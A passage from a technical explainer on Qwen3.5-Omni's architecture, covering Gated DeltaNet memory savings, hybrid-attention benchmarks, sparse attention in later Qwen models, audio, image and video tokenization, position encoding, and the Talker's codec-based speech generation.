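| KV cache | 5.4 GB | 21.5 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet states | 0.06 GB | None |
| Total for eight users | 43 GB | 172 GB |

The calculation only illustrates the design, because Alibaba has not published Qwen3.5-Omni's head counts. It also leaves out the Talker, which has its own cache.

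The Gated DeltaNet states take up little memory, even at four bytes per number. Each layer's states contain 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, as many as a full-attention layer stores for 512 tokens. At Qwen3.5-Omni's rates, that is 82 seconds of sound or less than a second of 720p video. Full attention needs less memory than Gated DeltaNet for shorter inputs, but about 440 times as much per layer for a ten-hour recording.

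A smaller cache also means less data to reread for each token of the answer. The active parameters (about 6 GB at two bytes each) and a full cache total 11.4 GB for the real model and 27.5 GB for the hypothetical one. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the main reason for using Gated DeltaNet is that it cuts traffic to and from the KV cache on long recordings and lets the same hardware serve more users.

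The Talker gains less because its context is shorter. The gain still matters because the Talker has to read its cache again for every codec frame, and people expect speech without gaps.

Gated DeltaNet and the sharing of keys and values among the 16 query heads both keep the KV cache small. Sharing saves more, since the cache would be eight times as large if each query head had its own keys and values. The hybrid layout can reduce the cache by at most a factor of four, because a quarter of the layers still store keys and values for every token.

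### Does it make the model worse?

In August 2026 the Qwen Team published a comparison in which replacing three-quarters of the full attention with a mechanism that needs less compute improved quality, at least on average, although such a change would be expected to reduce it somewhat.

The team trained three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and 28 layers. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer and something cheaper in the rest. In one of these, the cheaper layers were Gated DeltaNet. In the other, they used sliding-window attention, which looks back only a fixed distance, here 128 tokens. Each model trained on 400 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000, then on 80 billion more in sequences of about 32,000. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives these scores, in percent:

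| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
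| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E (programming in many languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| Average | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests and lost on EvalPlus. The sliding-window hybrid also beat full attention on average, although most of its layers could attend only 128 tokens back. Evidently a model does not need full attention in every layer to do well on tests like these.

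The size of the advantage is less certain. The team compared one checkpoint of each design, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On the two programming tests, for example, Gated DeltaNet scored 1.3 points lower than full attention on one and 7.75 points higher on the other. The team also cautions that the comparison does not show which component causes each improvement. Besides its memory, a Gated DeltaNet layer mixes neighboring tokens before it computes anything else, and this mixing might help on its own.

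The nine tests also omit the abilities that matter most for Qwen3.5-Omni. They all use text, so they provide no direct evidence about sound or video. Their questions are mostly short, and none tests whether the model can find a detail in a long input, where a fixed-size memory should perform worst.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

In the worked example, the keys for "mug" and "phone" are at right angles, so writing under one doesn't change the entry for the other. A state with two rows can hold only two such keys. Suppose the model now reads that a pair of glasses is on the shelf, with the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both. The layer stores the new fact correctly, but the entry for the phone changes from (1, 0), which clearly meant the table, to (0.36, 0.32), which could mean either the table or the shelf.

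Keys with 128 entries, as in Qwen3.5, leave room for 128 at right angles. A head can hold more associations than that if it tolerates some interference, and the model has many heads. But the number of associations that a state can return exactly is limited, while the input can keep growing. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by hiding a fact in a long text and asking for it back. They used models with 1.3 billion parameters and no full attention. The scores are the percentage of correct answers:

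| Hidden fact | Length of text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number | 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier | 2,000 tokens | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Long random identifier | 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Gated DeltaNet was usually the best of the three, but it still did badly on long enough texts. On the number test, its score dropped from 92.2 to 29.6 when the text grew from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. It also did worse than DeltaNet on the passkey test, probably because its decay gate weakened a fact it should have kept.

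These models were small, and a larger one has more and bigger states, but 8,000 tokens is only about 21 minutes of audio for Qwen3.5-Omni. If a caller reads out a booking reference near the start of a two-hour recording, a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers would have little chance of repeating it at the end.

The full-attention layers are meant to handle such cases. Every fourth layer still stores a separate key and value for each token, including those in the booking reference, and can look them up directly no matter how much input has followed. The Qwen Team writes that periodic full attention is particularly important for performance on long inputs.

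The best evidence that one full-attention layer in four is enough comes from a later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the team tested in a version that combined Gated DeltaNet and full attention in that ratio. It scored 99.81% on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, for texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. On MRCR, a harder test in which the model must find the right one of eight very similar passages, it scored 94.20% at 256,000 tokens, the full length of Qwen3.5-Omni's context. The MRCR score fell to 30.66% at 512,000 tokens, but the team had trained the model on sequences of only 256,000.

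Outside researchers tested the pattern at a much smaller scale in *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with the Qwen3.5 layout and one with the layout of OLMo 3, an open model that combines sliding-window and full attention, also in a three-to-one ratio. At 64,000 tokens, the Qwen3.5 layout scored 57.0 on RULER and the OLMo 3 layout scored 36.1. The setup favored the Qwen3.5 layout because the researchers tuned the training settings for it and reused them for the OLMo 3 layout, which also trained with about 16% less computation. They therefore focus on how each model changed during training and do not rank the two. Neither model used full attention in every layer, so the results cannot show how much recall the hybrid loses.

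The Hugging Face post *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* notes that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, from other Chinese laboratories, both use multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into a smaller vector but keeps one for every token. Every layer can therefore look up any earlier token, but the cache still grows with the input, only more slowly. Qwen's design saves more as the input gets longer, but relies on a quarter of the layers for exact recall. The Qwen Team did not include multi-head latent attention among the three designs it compared, so its results don't show which approach is better.

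### What later Qwen models changed

Alibaba has kept Gated DeltaNet in its newer models and replaced the full attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. It still has three Gated DeltaNet layers in every four, but the fourth now uses Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), which picks out a small part of the context and ignores the rest:

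1. A small extra network, the indexer, averages its keys over blocks of four tokens and scores each block against the current token.
2. The layer selects up to 512 blocks with the highest scores, or 2,048 tokens, and adds any tokens at the end that do not yet fill a block.
3. Ordinary attention runs on the selected tokens only.

With a context of 262,144 tokens, the main attention step uses fewer than 1% of the tokens. The indexer still has to scan the whole context, but its keys are smaller and there are only a quarter as many. In the team's tests with a million-token context, the attention step ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention when processing the input and 4.9 times as fast when generating the answer. QSA mostly saves time rather than storage, since the model has to keep every key and value in case a later token uses it.

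The model learned this way of attending only after training with full attention. The team first trained the indexer for about 2 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention would focus on, then trained the indexer and the rest of the network together for roughly 200 billion tokens.

On eight short tests, the average rose slightly with QSA, from 75.9 to 76.8. The effect on recall depended on the length of the text:

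| MRCR score at | Full attention in every fourth layer | QSA in every fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| 256,000 tokens | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| 512,000 tokens | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| 1 million tokens | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Full attention was slightly ahead up to 256,000 tokens, but QSA did better on texts longer than any in training, perhaps because ignoring most of the context also removes much of the irrelevant text. At Qwen3.5-Omni's context length, the older design is therefore slower but no worse at recall, at least in these text tests.

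Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also carries each token's information through the stack in four parallel vectors instead of one. It adds a large table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens, which the model can look up instead of computing. Before fine-tuning, it beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on eight of fourteen tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others, with about a ninth of the training computation. The team also changed the training method, so QSA and Gated DeltaNet account for only part of the improvement.

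Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, correctly presented the model as a preview of the next generation. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on 16 November 2026, combines Gated DeltaNet with QSA, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. Its backbone has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active. The much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B followed in early December with open weights. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a mix of linear and sparse attention, which fits the same design. Its language model has as many parameters as that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but it accepts more than a million tokens without any extension, about four times as many as the older model.

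## How sound, images and video become tokens

Text, sound and images all reach the Thinker as vectors of the same length. The model looks up the embedding of each text token in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. For sound and images, encoders compute the vectors from the input instead, so two recordings of the same word produce different vectors.

### From sound wave to tokens

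A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. The system first converts it to 16,000 measurements a second, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. That rate preserves frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, enough for clear speech, but loses the highest overtones of a cymbal.

The system then converts the sound into a mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. It takes 25 milliseconds of sound (400 measurements), computes the energy in 128 bands, moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how finely people hear differences in pitch. One second of sound becomes 100 columns of 128 numbers.

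AuT turns these columns into tokens. Four convolution blocks slide small learned filters over the spectrogram and reduce the number of time steps by a factor of 16, presumably by halving it four times. This leaves 6.25 steps a second, or one every 160 milliseconds. Attention layers then add information from the surrounding sound to each step, and an adapter converts the result into a form the Thinker can use.

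The Qwen Team trained AuT from scratch on 40 million hours of transcribed audio, using an encoder and a decoder that generated text from the encoder's output. Qwen3.5-Omni uses only the encoder because the Thinker generates the text instead.

### Fewer tokens for each second of sound

Each new generation of the Omni models has halved the audio token rate. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* gives 40 milliseconds of sound per token, and the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives 80. The last column below applies Qwen3.5-Omni's context length to all three rates, although the older models had shorter contexts.

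| Model | Sound per token | Tokens per hour | Sound that fits in 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 40 ms | 90,000 | 2.9 hours |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80 ms | 45,000 | 5.8 hours |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 160 ms | 22,500 | 11.7 hours |

A ten-hour recording therefore fills 86% of the context and leaves 37,144 tokens for everything else. At Qwen3-Omni's higher rate, the same recording would take 450,000 tokens and would not fit in the context.

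According to its customer guide, *Qwen-Omni*, Alibaba Cloud charges for 7 tokens per second of sound instead of 6.25, probably because of rounding. Even at 7 tokens a second, ten hours of sound would fit in the context, with about 10,000 tokens to spare. The guide's three-hour limit on uploads must have a cause other than the size of the context, because three hours of sound fill only about a quarter of it.

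Halving the token rate also halves the space that sound takes up in the Thinker's KV cache. For a stretch of sound of fixed length, AuT's attention layers make only a quarter as many comparisons, because half as many tokens each attend to half as many others.

Each audio token covers 160 milliseconds, so short sounds may blur together. People produce roughly 10 to 15 speech sounds a second, so a token often covers two of them, and in fast speech it can cover more than a syllable. The token's vector is probably large enough to represent them, since 160 milliseconds of spectrogram contains 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, which happens to be the vector's length in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But attention gives one weight to the whole token. If a click and the start of a word fall into the same 160 milliseconds, AuT has to store both in a form that the Thinker's later layers can separate.

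Timing could also be less precise, although a vector can in principle indicate where within its 160 milliseconds a sound begins. Alibaba Cloud shows sample song lyrics with a time for each line. All but one of these times are multiples of 40 milliseconds, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't show how accurate they are.

The team has not published a comparison of the same model at both rates. At the lower rate, Omni-Plus transcribes careful speech accurately. It got 1.11% of words wrong on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 2.23% on the harder part. Rapid conversation or overlapping voices would better test what the longer tokens lose.

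### One encoder for live and recorded sound

A long attention window lets AuT use more of the surrounding sound for each token. This helps when a cough covers part of a word, for example, because the rest of the sentence may make the word obvious. But in a live call the speaker has not yet said the rest of the sentence, and an encoder that waits for it delays the reply.

Qwen2.5-Omni always used two-second blocks. For Qwen3-Omni, the team varied the window from one to eight seconds during training so that the same weights would work at any size in that range. A live call can use a short window so that AuT can finish its tokens while the user is still talking. An uploaded file can use a longer one.

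Qwen3.5-Omni keeps the variable window, but its report does not give the sizes. If they are unchanged, a window contains about 6 to 50 tokens. Either way, AuT can only relate sounds that are close together in time, so the Thinker has to recognize that a voice at minute 40 of a meeting belongs to someone who last spoke at minute 3.

### Images

The vision encoder comes from the Qwen3.5 text-and-image models. The Qwen3.5-Omni report lists its type as SigLIP2, a Google encoder that learned to match images with their captions. The Qwen team trained its version on images and video.

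A copy of an open Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts configuration on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives the image encoder's dimensions. The encoder cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a vector of 1,152 numbers. These vectors pass through 27 attention layers with 16 heads each, which together have about 410 million parameters. The encoder then merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one vector, which has 2,048 numbers in this model, so each token the language model receives covers 32 × 32 pixels.

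Qwen3-VL, an earlier model for images and video, gave its language model features from several levels inside the encoder as well as the encoder's final output. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes this method, called DeepStack. The list of levels is empty in the Qwen3.5 configuration, so Qwen3.5-Omni probably doesn't use these extra features.

Alibaba Cloud also counts one token for every 32 × 32 pixels in Qwen3.5-Omni, with a minimum of 4 tokens per image and a maximum of 1,280. A phone photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels is far over the maximum, so the system shrinks it to 1,312 × 960 pixels, or 41 × 30 = 1,230 tokens, according to the guide's sample code. Lettering 12 pixels high in the original is then about 4 pixels high, which is too small to read. Cropping the photo first can keep the small print on a label readable.

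### Video

The system uses only some of a video's frames, sampled at a rate that varies from one video to another. The Qwen3.5-Omni report says this preserves as much visual information as possible while keeping the frames aligned with the sound, but it does not explain how the system chooses the rate.

Alibaba Cloud's sample code for Qwen3-Omni, for example, takes two frames a second from a video, up to a maximum of 128 frames. The rate therefore drops for clips longer than 64 seconds, falling to 0.85 frames a second for a 150-second clip, the longest that model accepts.

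If 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second filled the whole context, each second would take about 655 tokens. This estimate can be checked against the open models. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B / video_preprocessor_config.json*, a copy of the video settings for a small Qwen3.5 model, specifies the same patch size and also merges four patches into one. It merges frames in pairs too, so each token covers a 32 × 32 pixel square in two successive frames.

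A 720p frame is 1,280 × 720 pixels. Since 720 is not a multiple of 32, the system must resize the frame, say to 1,280 × 704, which gives 40 × 22 = 880 tokens. The table shows how pairing frames affects the total.

| 720p video at one frame a second | Tokens per second, with sound | Video that fits in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame separate | 886 | 296 seconds |
| Frames merged in pairs | 446 | 587 seconds |

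With merging, 400 seconds of video take about 178,500 tokens, or 68% of the context; without it, they would not fit. The claim of "over 400 seconds" is therefore consistent with the open settings, which leave room for longer video, and 655 tokens a second is an upper limit. At the lower rate of about 446 tokens a second, the Talker's 64k context would hold nearly two and a half minutes of such video.

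The open settings cap the total number of pixels in a video at about 25 million, or 27 frames of 720p, and the software shrinks longer videos to stay below the cap. These settings would have to be changed to process 400 seconds at full resolution, so Alibaba must use a much higher limit to reach its own figure.

Alibaba Cloud's one-hour limit on video involves a trade-off between resolution and frame rate. For a quick, low-cost review of a long video, the guide recommends at most 230,400 pixels per frame (640 × 360), which comes to about 220 tokens. The guide also allows up to 2,048 images for a video supplied as separate frames. If the same limit applies to video files, an hour of video gets one frame every 1.8 seconds and needs 247,780 tokens with sound, which just fits in the context. At 720p, the context has room for only about one frame every seven seconds. That is enough for a lecture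 with slides, but it could miss a goal in a football match.

### Text

The text tokenizer also comes from Qwen3.5. It uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens as a new token. Common words become single tokens, while rare words take several. The tokenizer can encode any text because it can always fall back on single bytes.

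The vocabulary grew from about 150,000 pieces to 250,000 (248,320 after padding, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis). The Qwen Team reports that this makes encoding and decoding 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages. At the top of that range, a text that took 160 tokens now takes 100. The gain should be largest in languages that had few pieces of their own in the old vocabulary. A Thai letter, for example, takes three bytes, so a Thai word without its own piece can need many tokens.

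Shorter token sequences also make answers faster, because the Thinker generates one token at a time. However, the larger vocabulary makes the model bigger. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, the input table has 509 million parameters, about 200 million more than with the old vocabulary. The open configuration has a separate table of the same size for choosing output tokens.

### Coordinates in time and space

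All these tokens form one sequence, but their order alone poorly reflects where things are. Two vertically adjacent patches in a 720p frame, for example, are 40 tokens apart. TM-RoPE (Time-aligned Multimodal Rotary Position Embedding) therefore gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width.

In ordinary rotary position encoding, each token has one position number. Attention treats the entries of a query or key as pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the position. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, one pair of entries adds this amount to the dot product:

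|*q*| |*k*| cos(φ + (*m* − *n*)θ)

|*q*| and |*k*| are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per position. The result depends on the positions only through their difference, *m* − *n*, so it reflects how far apart two tokens are, wherever they occur. Different pairs of coordinates have different values of θ. A large θ rotates the arrows enough to distinguish neighboring positions, while a small θ rotates them slowly enough to be useful over long distances.

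TM-RoPE divides the rotation angles among time, height and width. The older M-RoPE assigned the 16 fastest-changing angles to time, which captured small changes well but made it harder to handle sequences longer than those in training. In Qwen3-Omni, TM-RoPE assigns 24 angles to time and 20 each to height and width, interleaved so that each coordinate has both fast and slow ones.

In this example, a short clip comes at the start of the input. The system takes a frame every 0.8 seconds and merges frames in pairs, so each pair covers 1.6 seconds. One step in Qwen3.5-Omni's time coordinate is 160 milliseconds. Rows and columns are numbered from zero, and the table leaves out the timestamps discussed below.

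| Token | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound at 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound at 0.16 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First frame pair, row 3, column 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| First frame pair, row 4, column 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Sound at 1.6 s | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second frame pair, row 3, column 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

If a dog barks at 1.6 seconds, the bark and the picture of the dog's open mouth both get the time number 10, which helps the model connect them. The position numbers for the same spot in two frame pairs differ only in time. Text and sound have no place in the picture, so their three numbers are equal, and for them TM-RoPE works like ordinary RoPE. After the clip, the next kind of input starts at one more than the highest number used so far in any coordinate.

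Qwen2.5-Omni arranged video and sound in fixed two-second chunks, with the images before the sound in each chunk. Qwen3-Omni dropped the chunks and aligned the two streams directly by their time numbers, and Qwen3.5-Omni does the same.

### Written timestamps

The Qwen Team found two problems with relying on these time numbers for long videos. One is that the numbers become large and sparse, which weakens the model's grasp of events far apart in time. An hour has 22,500 steps of 160 milliseconds, but an hour-long video of 2,048 frames, grouped in pairs, uses only 1,024 of them, so consecutive pairs are about 22 steps apart. A likely reason for the weakness is that the fast angles turn too far between pairs. At one radian per step, the usual value for the fastest angle, 22 steps are three and a half full turns, so the resulting direction shows little about how much time has passed.

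The other problem is the cost of training data. Consecutive frame pairs are about 6 steps apart at two frames a second and 25 steps apart at one frame every two seconds. To handle both spacings, the model needs many examples spread evenly over different frame rates.

To address this, the system inserts a timestamp in seconds, written as ordinary text, before each group of video patches from the same moment. It also inserts timestamps into sound at random intervals. Qwen3-VL had already made a similar change for video, switching from time-based position encoding to textual timestamps.

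Text timestamps have the advantage of giving the model the time itself, since rotary encoding encodes only how far apart two tokens are. To answer "When does the dog bark?", the Thinker can find the nearest timestamp and copy or adjust it. Timestamps also reach every layer in the same way as other tokens, whereas TM-RoPE probably acts directly only in the full-attention layers.

It is less clear how much of the old scheme remains. The Qwen3.5-Omni report criticizes tying time numbers to the clock, but then describes video numbers that still follow the clock in steps of 160 milliseconds. That passage closely follows the Qwen3-Omni report, so it could be left over from there. But the team changed the step from 80 milliseconds to 160, which suggests that the description is current and that the model uses both these numbers and timestamps. If so, the numbers are still sparse, and the timestamps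 compensate for this.

Timestamps add tokens to the context. The team calls the increase slight but gives no figure and has not published the timestamp format. If a timestamp takes ten tokens, 720p video at one frame a second grows by about 1%, because each frame pair already needs 880 tokens. The hour-long video at low resolution grows by about 4%. The percentage increase could be much larger for sound, which uses so few tokens that one ten-token timestamp every ten seconds would add 16%. A ten-hour recording would then take 261,000 tokens and leave only about 1,100 for the question and answer, so timestamps must be shorter or farther apart in recordings that long.

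The Qwen Team writes that timestamps make the model's perception of time more precise and robust, but it reports no ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. The evidence from Qwen3-VL also lacks an ablation. The Decoder reported that the largest version of Qwen3-VL found single frames hidden in two-hour videos with 99.5% accuracy. That test measures whether a model can find and analyze a frame, and nobody ran it on a version without timestamps.

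Qwen3.5-Omni's results on SongFormBench are more relevant to whether the timestamps work. In this test, a model divides a song into parts such as verse and chorus and gives the time of each boundary. On the Western songs, Omni-Plus scored 85.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.9 when a boundary could be off by three seconds. When it could be off by only half a second, Omni-Plus scored 72.9 and Gemini scored 46.8. Working timestamps could explain why Omni-Plus's score dropped much less, but so could training on songs with labeled boundaries.

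## How the Talker produces sound

The Thinker receives sound as vectors of continuous numbers, but the Talker generates speech as codec frames, whose entries come from fixed codebooks.

### Why speech needs tokens

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, choosing one and repeating. This requires a fixed list of options, and raw sound has no convenient one. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime Java SDK* specifies the model's output as 24,000 16-bit measurements a second. At that rate, a 1.2-second answer such as "Yes, it's still on" would consist of 28,800 measurements, each with 65,536 possible values. A model that generated them one at a time would need 28,800 steps for those four words.

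A network that instead outputs longer pieces of sound directly as continuous numbers has difficulty because people say the same sentence in different ways. If half the speakers in the training data end a sentence with a rising pitch and half with a falling one, a network that learns to minimize its average error will produce a flat pitch that nobody used. A network that predicts tokens can give each version a probability of 50% and then pick one.

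Diffusion models solve the same problem without tokens, by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps, but this takes more computation.

### Residual vector quantization

The Talker chooses from a list of options supplied by a speech codec. The codec's encoder compresses a slice of sound into a vector and replaces it with the closest entry in a codebook. A single codebook would need an entry for every sound in every voice, at every pitch and loudness. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) avoids this by using a series of small codebooks, where each one after the first describes the error left by those before it.

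As a simplified example, suppose the codec has to store the single number 37 using three codebooks with four entries each.

| Codebook | Entries | Value to describe | Closest entry | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60, −20, 20, 60 | 37 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | −15, −5, 5, 15 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | −3.75, −1.25, 1.25, 3.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The codec stores only the positions of the chosen entries (third, fourth, third). To recover the value, the decoder adds the entries and gets 36.25. The three codebooks contain 12 numbers but can represent 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different values.

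A real codec does the same with vectors. If *r*₀ is the encoder's vector, codebook *i* contributes the entry *e*ᵢ closest to *r*ᵢ₋₁, and the next codebook receives the error *r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ − *e*ᵢ. The decoder takes the sum of all the entries as its input.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* names the model's codec, Qwen3.5-Omni-Audio-Tokenizer, but does not give the number or size of its codebooks. The most similar published codec is from Qwen's text-to-speech models. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes it as having 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries each and producing 12.5 frames a second. Each frame combines one entry from each codebook, so the 32,768 stored entries can form about 10⁵³ different frames. Identifying an entry takes 11 bits, so a second of speech takes 2,200 bits, compared with 384,000 for the uncompressed sound.

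During training, an existing speech model called WavLM guided the first of the 16 codebooks toward the content of the speech. The other 15 form the RVQ series and add the details that the first leaves out, such as the character of the voice. The team trained the codec against a second network that learned to distinguish the codec's output from real recordings, which pushed the codec toward natural sound.

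The Talker's speech lacks any detail that its codec cannot represent. To measure this loss, the Qwen Team encoded and decoded 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings. The reconstructed voices scored 0.95 for similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Moshi's codec, Mimi, scored 0.87 with the same frame rate and the same number and size of codebooks, so a codec's training matters as well as its capacity.

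Longer frames mean fewer steps for the Talker, but each frame has to represent more sound. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that cutting the frame rate from 25 to 12.5 a second made speech less accurate and less like the sample voice when the codebook stayed at 6,561 entries. Enlarging the codebook to 59,049 entries recovered the loss, reducing the error rate in Chinese at the lower frame rate from 2.59% to 1.23%. RVQ can add capacity with fewer added entries, since an extra codebook of 2,048 entries multiplies the number of possible frames by 2,048.

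### Generating one frame

Qwen3.5-Omni largely keeps the procedure that the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes:

1. The Talker's backbone (its main network) receives a vector that combines all the entries of the latest frame. Using this and the earlier context, it computes probabilities for the first codebook and picks an entry.
2. The MTP module predicts the second entry, then the third, and so on until the frame is complete. Each prediction takes the earlier entries into account.
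3. Code2Wav converts the finished frame into the next piece of the sound wave, using the frames before it as context.
4. The finished frame goes back to the backbone, which starts on the next one.

The MTP module has to choose corrections in order because the right correction depends on the entries already chosen. In the example above, suppose 37 and 43 would both sound natural. The codec represents 37 as 20 + 15 + 1.25 = 36.25, and 43 as 60 − 15 − 1.25 = 43.75. If the system chose the entries independently, it might combine 60 with 15 and 1.25 to get 76.25, which is far from both 37 and 43.

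If the backbone predicted the entries for all 16 codebooks itself, it would need 16 steps per frame instead of one, and its context would fill up 16 times as fast. The MTP module predicts the rest instead, and it needs only a small cache of fixed size because it starts again with every frame.

In Qwen3-Omni, the last model with published component sizes, the MTP module had only 80 million parameters but took 14 milliseconds per frame. The much larger backbone took about 7 milliseconds, and Code2Wav took 3. The MTP module runs once for every remaining entry, and each run must wait for the previous one to finish.

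In Omni-Flash, the backbone and the MTP module together take 14.2 milliseconds per frame, down from about 21 in Qwen3-Omni. The team does not explain the improvement, and different hardware may account for some of it.

### How long a frame lasts

The Qwen3.5-Omni report does not state how much speech a frame covers, but its timing figures suggest 80 milliseconds. The real-time factor is the time needed to generate speech divided by the length of that speech, so dividing the Talker's time per token by the reported factor should give the length of a frame.

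| Variant and simultaneous requests | Talker time per token (audio / video input) | Reported real-time factor | Implied frame length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 1 | 14.2 / 14.2 ms | 0.178 | 80 ms |
| Flash, 4 | 16.9 / 17.0 ms | 0.211 | 80–81 ms |
| Flash, 8 | 20.5 / 20.6 ms | 0.257 | 80 ms |
| Plus, 1 | 14.9 / 14.9 ms | 0.187 | 80 ms |
| Plus, 4 | 21.0 / 21.3 ms | 0.267 | 79–80 ms |
| Plus, 8 | 25.8 / 27.1 ms | 0.334 | 77–81 ms |

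This is an inference, but it is consistent with all six cases. It also fits with Qwen3-Omni, which used 80-millisecond frames and whose way of representing speech the new model adopts. If it is right, Qwen3.5-Omni takes in sound at 6.25 tokens a second, half the previous generation's rate, but still produces it at 12.5 frames a second.

The calculation also shows that the team changed how it computes the real-time factor. Qwen3-Omni's factor of 0.47 included the time for the Thinker and Code2Wav, while Omni-Flash's 0.178 does not. Adding those times to Omni-Flash's figure gives about 0.30. Neither number includes any extra time the Talker may spend on the text tokens mixed into its stream.

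At 12.5 frames a second, the Talker's 64k context could hold 87 minutes of its own speech if it held nothing else. If the backbone generated 16 entries per frame, the limit would be less than five and a half minutes. A live session can last up to 120 minutes, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*. If the model speaks for half of that time, its speech takes 45,000 positions. The user's hour of sound would take another 22,500, bringing the total to 67,500, slightly more than the context can hold, before counting any text.

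### Playing sound from the first frame

Code2Wav is causal, meaning it uses only the current frame and earlier ones, so it can produce 80 milliseconds of sound (1,920 audio samples) as soon as the first frame is complete. The user can hear this sound while the Talker generates the next frame, which takes much less than 80 milliseconds.

Qwen2.5-Omni had to wait longer before playing sound because its decoder also used later tokens. A diffusion model first turned the Talker's tokens into a mel spectrogram, and another network turned the spectrogram into sound. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, the diffusion model processed tokens in blocks, using the two blocks before the current one and the one after it. The Talker therefore had to finish the second block before the system could play the first.

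The Qwen2.5-Omni report does not give the block size, but an alternative version of Qwen3-TTS with a similar decoder shows how long such a wait can be. Its blocks contain 8 tokens of 40 milliseconds each. The language model must generate 16 tokens, or 640 milliseconds of speech, before the decoder can start. The second network also looks 130 milliseconds ahead, so the first packet contains only about 190 milliseconds of sound.

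The diffusion decoder is slower as well. The Qwen Team tested both kinds of decoder with text-to-speech models of the same size. For a single request, decoding a packet took 25 milliseconds with diffusion and 4 with the convolutional network. With six requests at once, the times were 147 and 5 milliseconds.

The simpler decoder works because the frames contain more information. The diffusion version of Qwen3-TTS uses one codebook with 32,768 entries at 25 tokens a second, or 375 bits a second. The version with 16 codebooks uses almost six times as many bits. The diffusion model therefore has to fill in many details of the voice that the convolutional network gets from the codebooks.

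Much of the computation has moved from the decoder to the MTP module, which makes single requests slightly slower. For one request, the version with 16 codebooks had a real-time factor of 0.313, compared with 0.253 for the diffusion version. With six requests it was faster, at 0.463 compared with 0.725.

A system that can play a single frame may still send several together. Qwen3-TTS groups four frames into a packet containing 320 milliseconds of audio, because very small packets create too much overhead. Qwen3.5-Omni's first packet probably contains fewer frames, since the Talker in Omni-Plus delivers its first chunk of speech after 54 milliseconds and would need about 60 to generate four frames at its normal rate.

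### Describing a voice to the Talker

A conventional speaker embedding has a fixed length, regardless of how long the recording is. It can represent the general character of a voice, such as its pitch range and roughness, but has little room for details such as a pause before a name, a stretched vowel or a rise in volume toward the end of a sentence.

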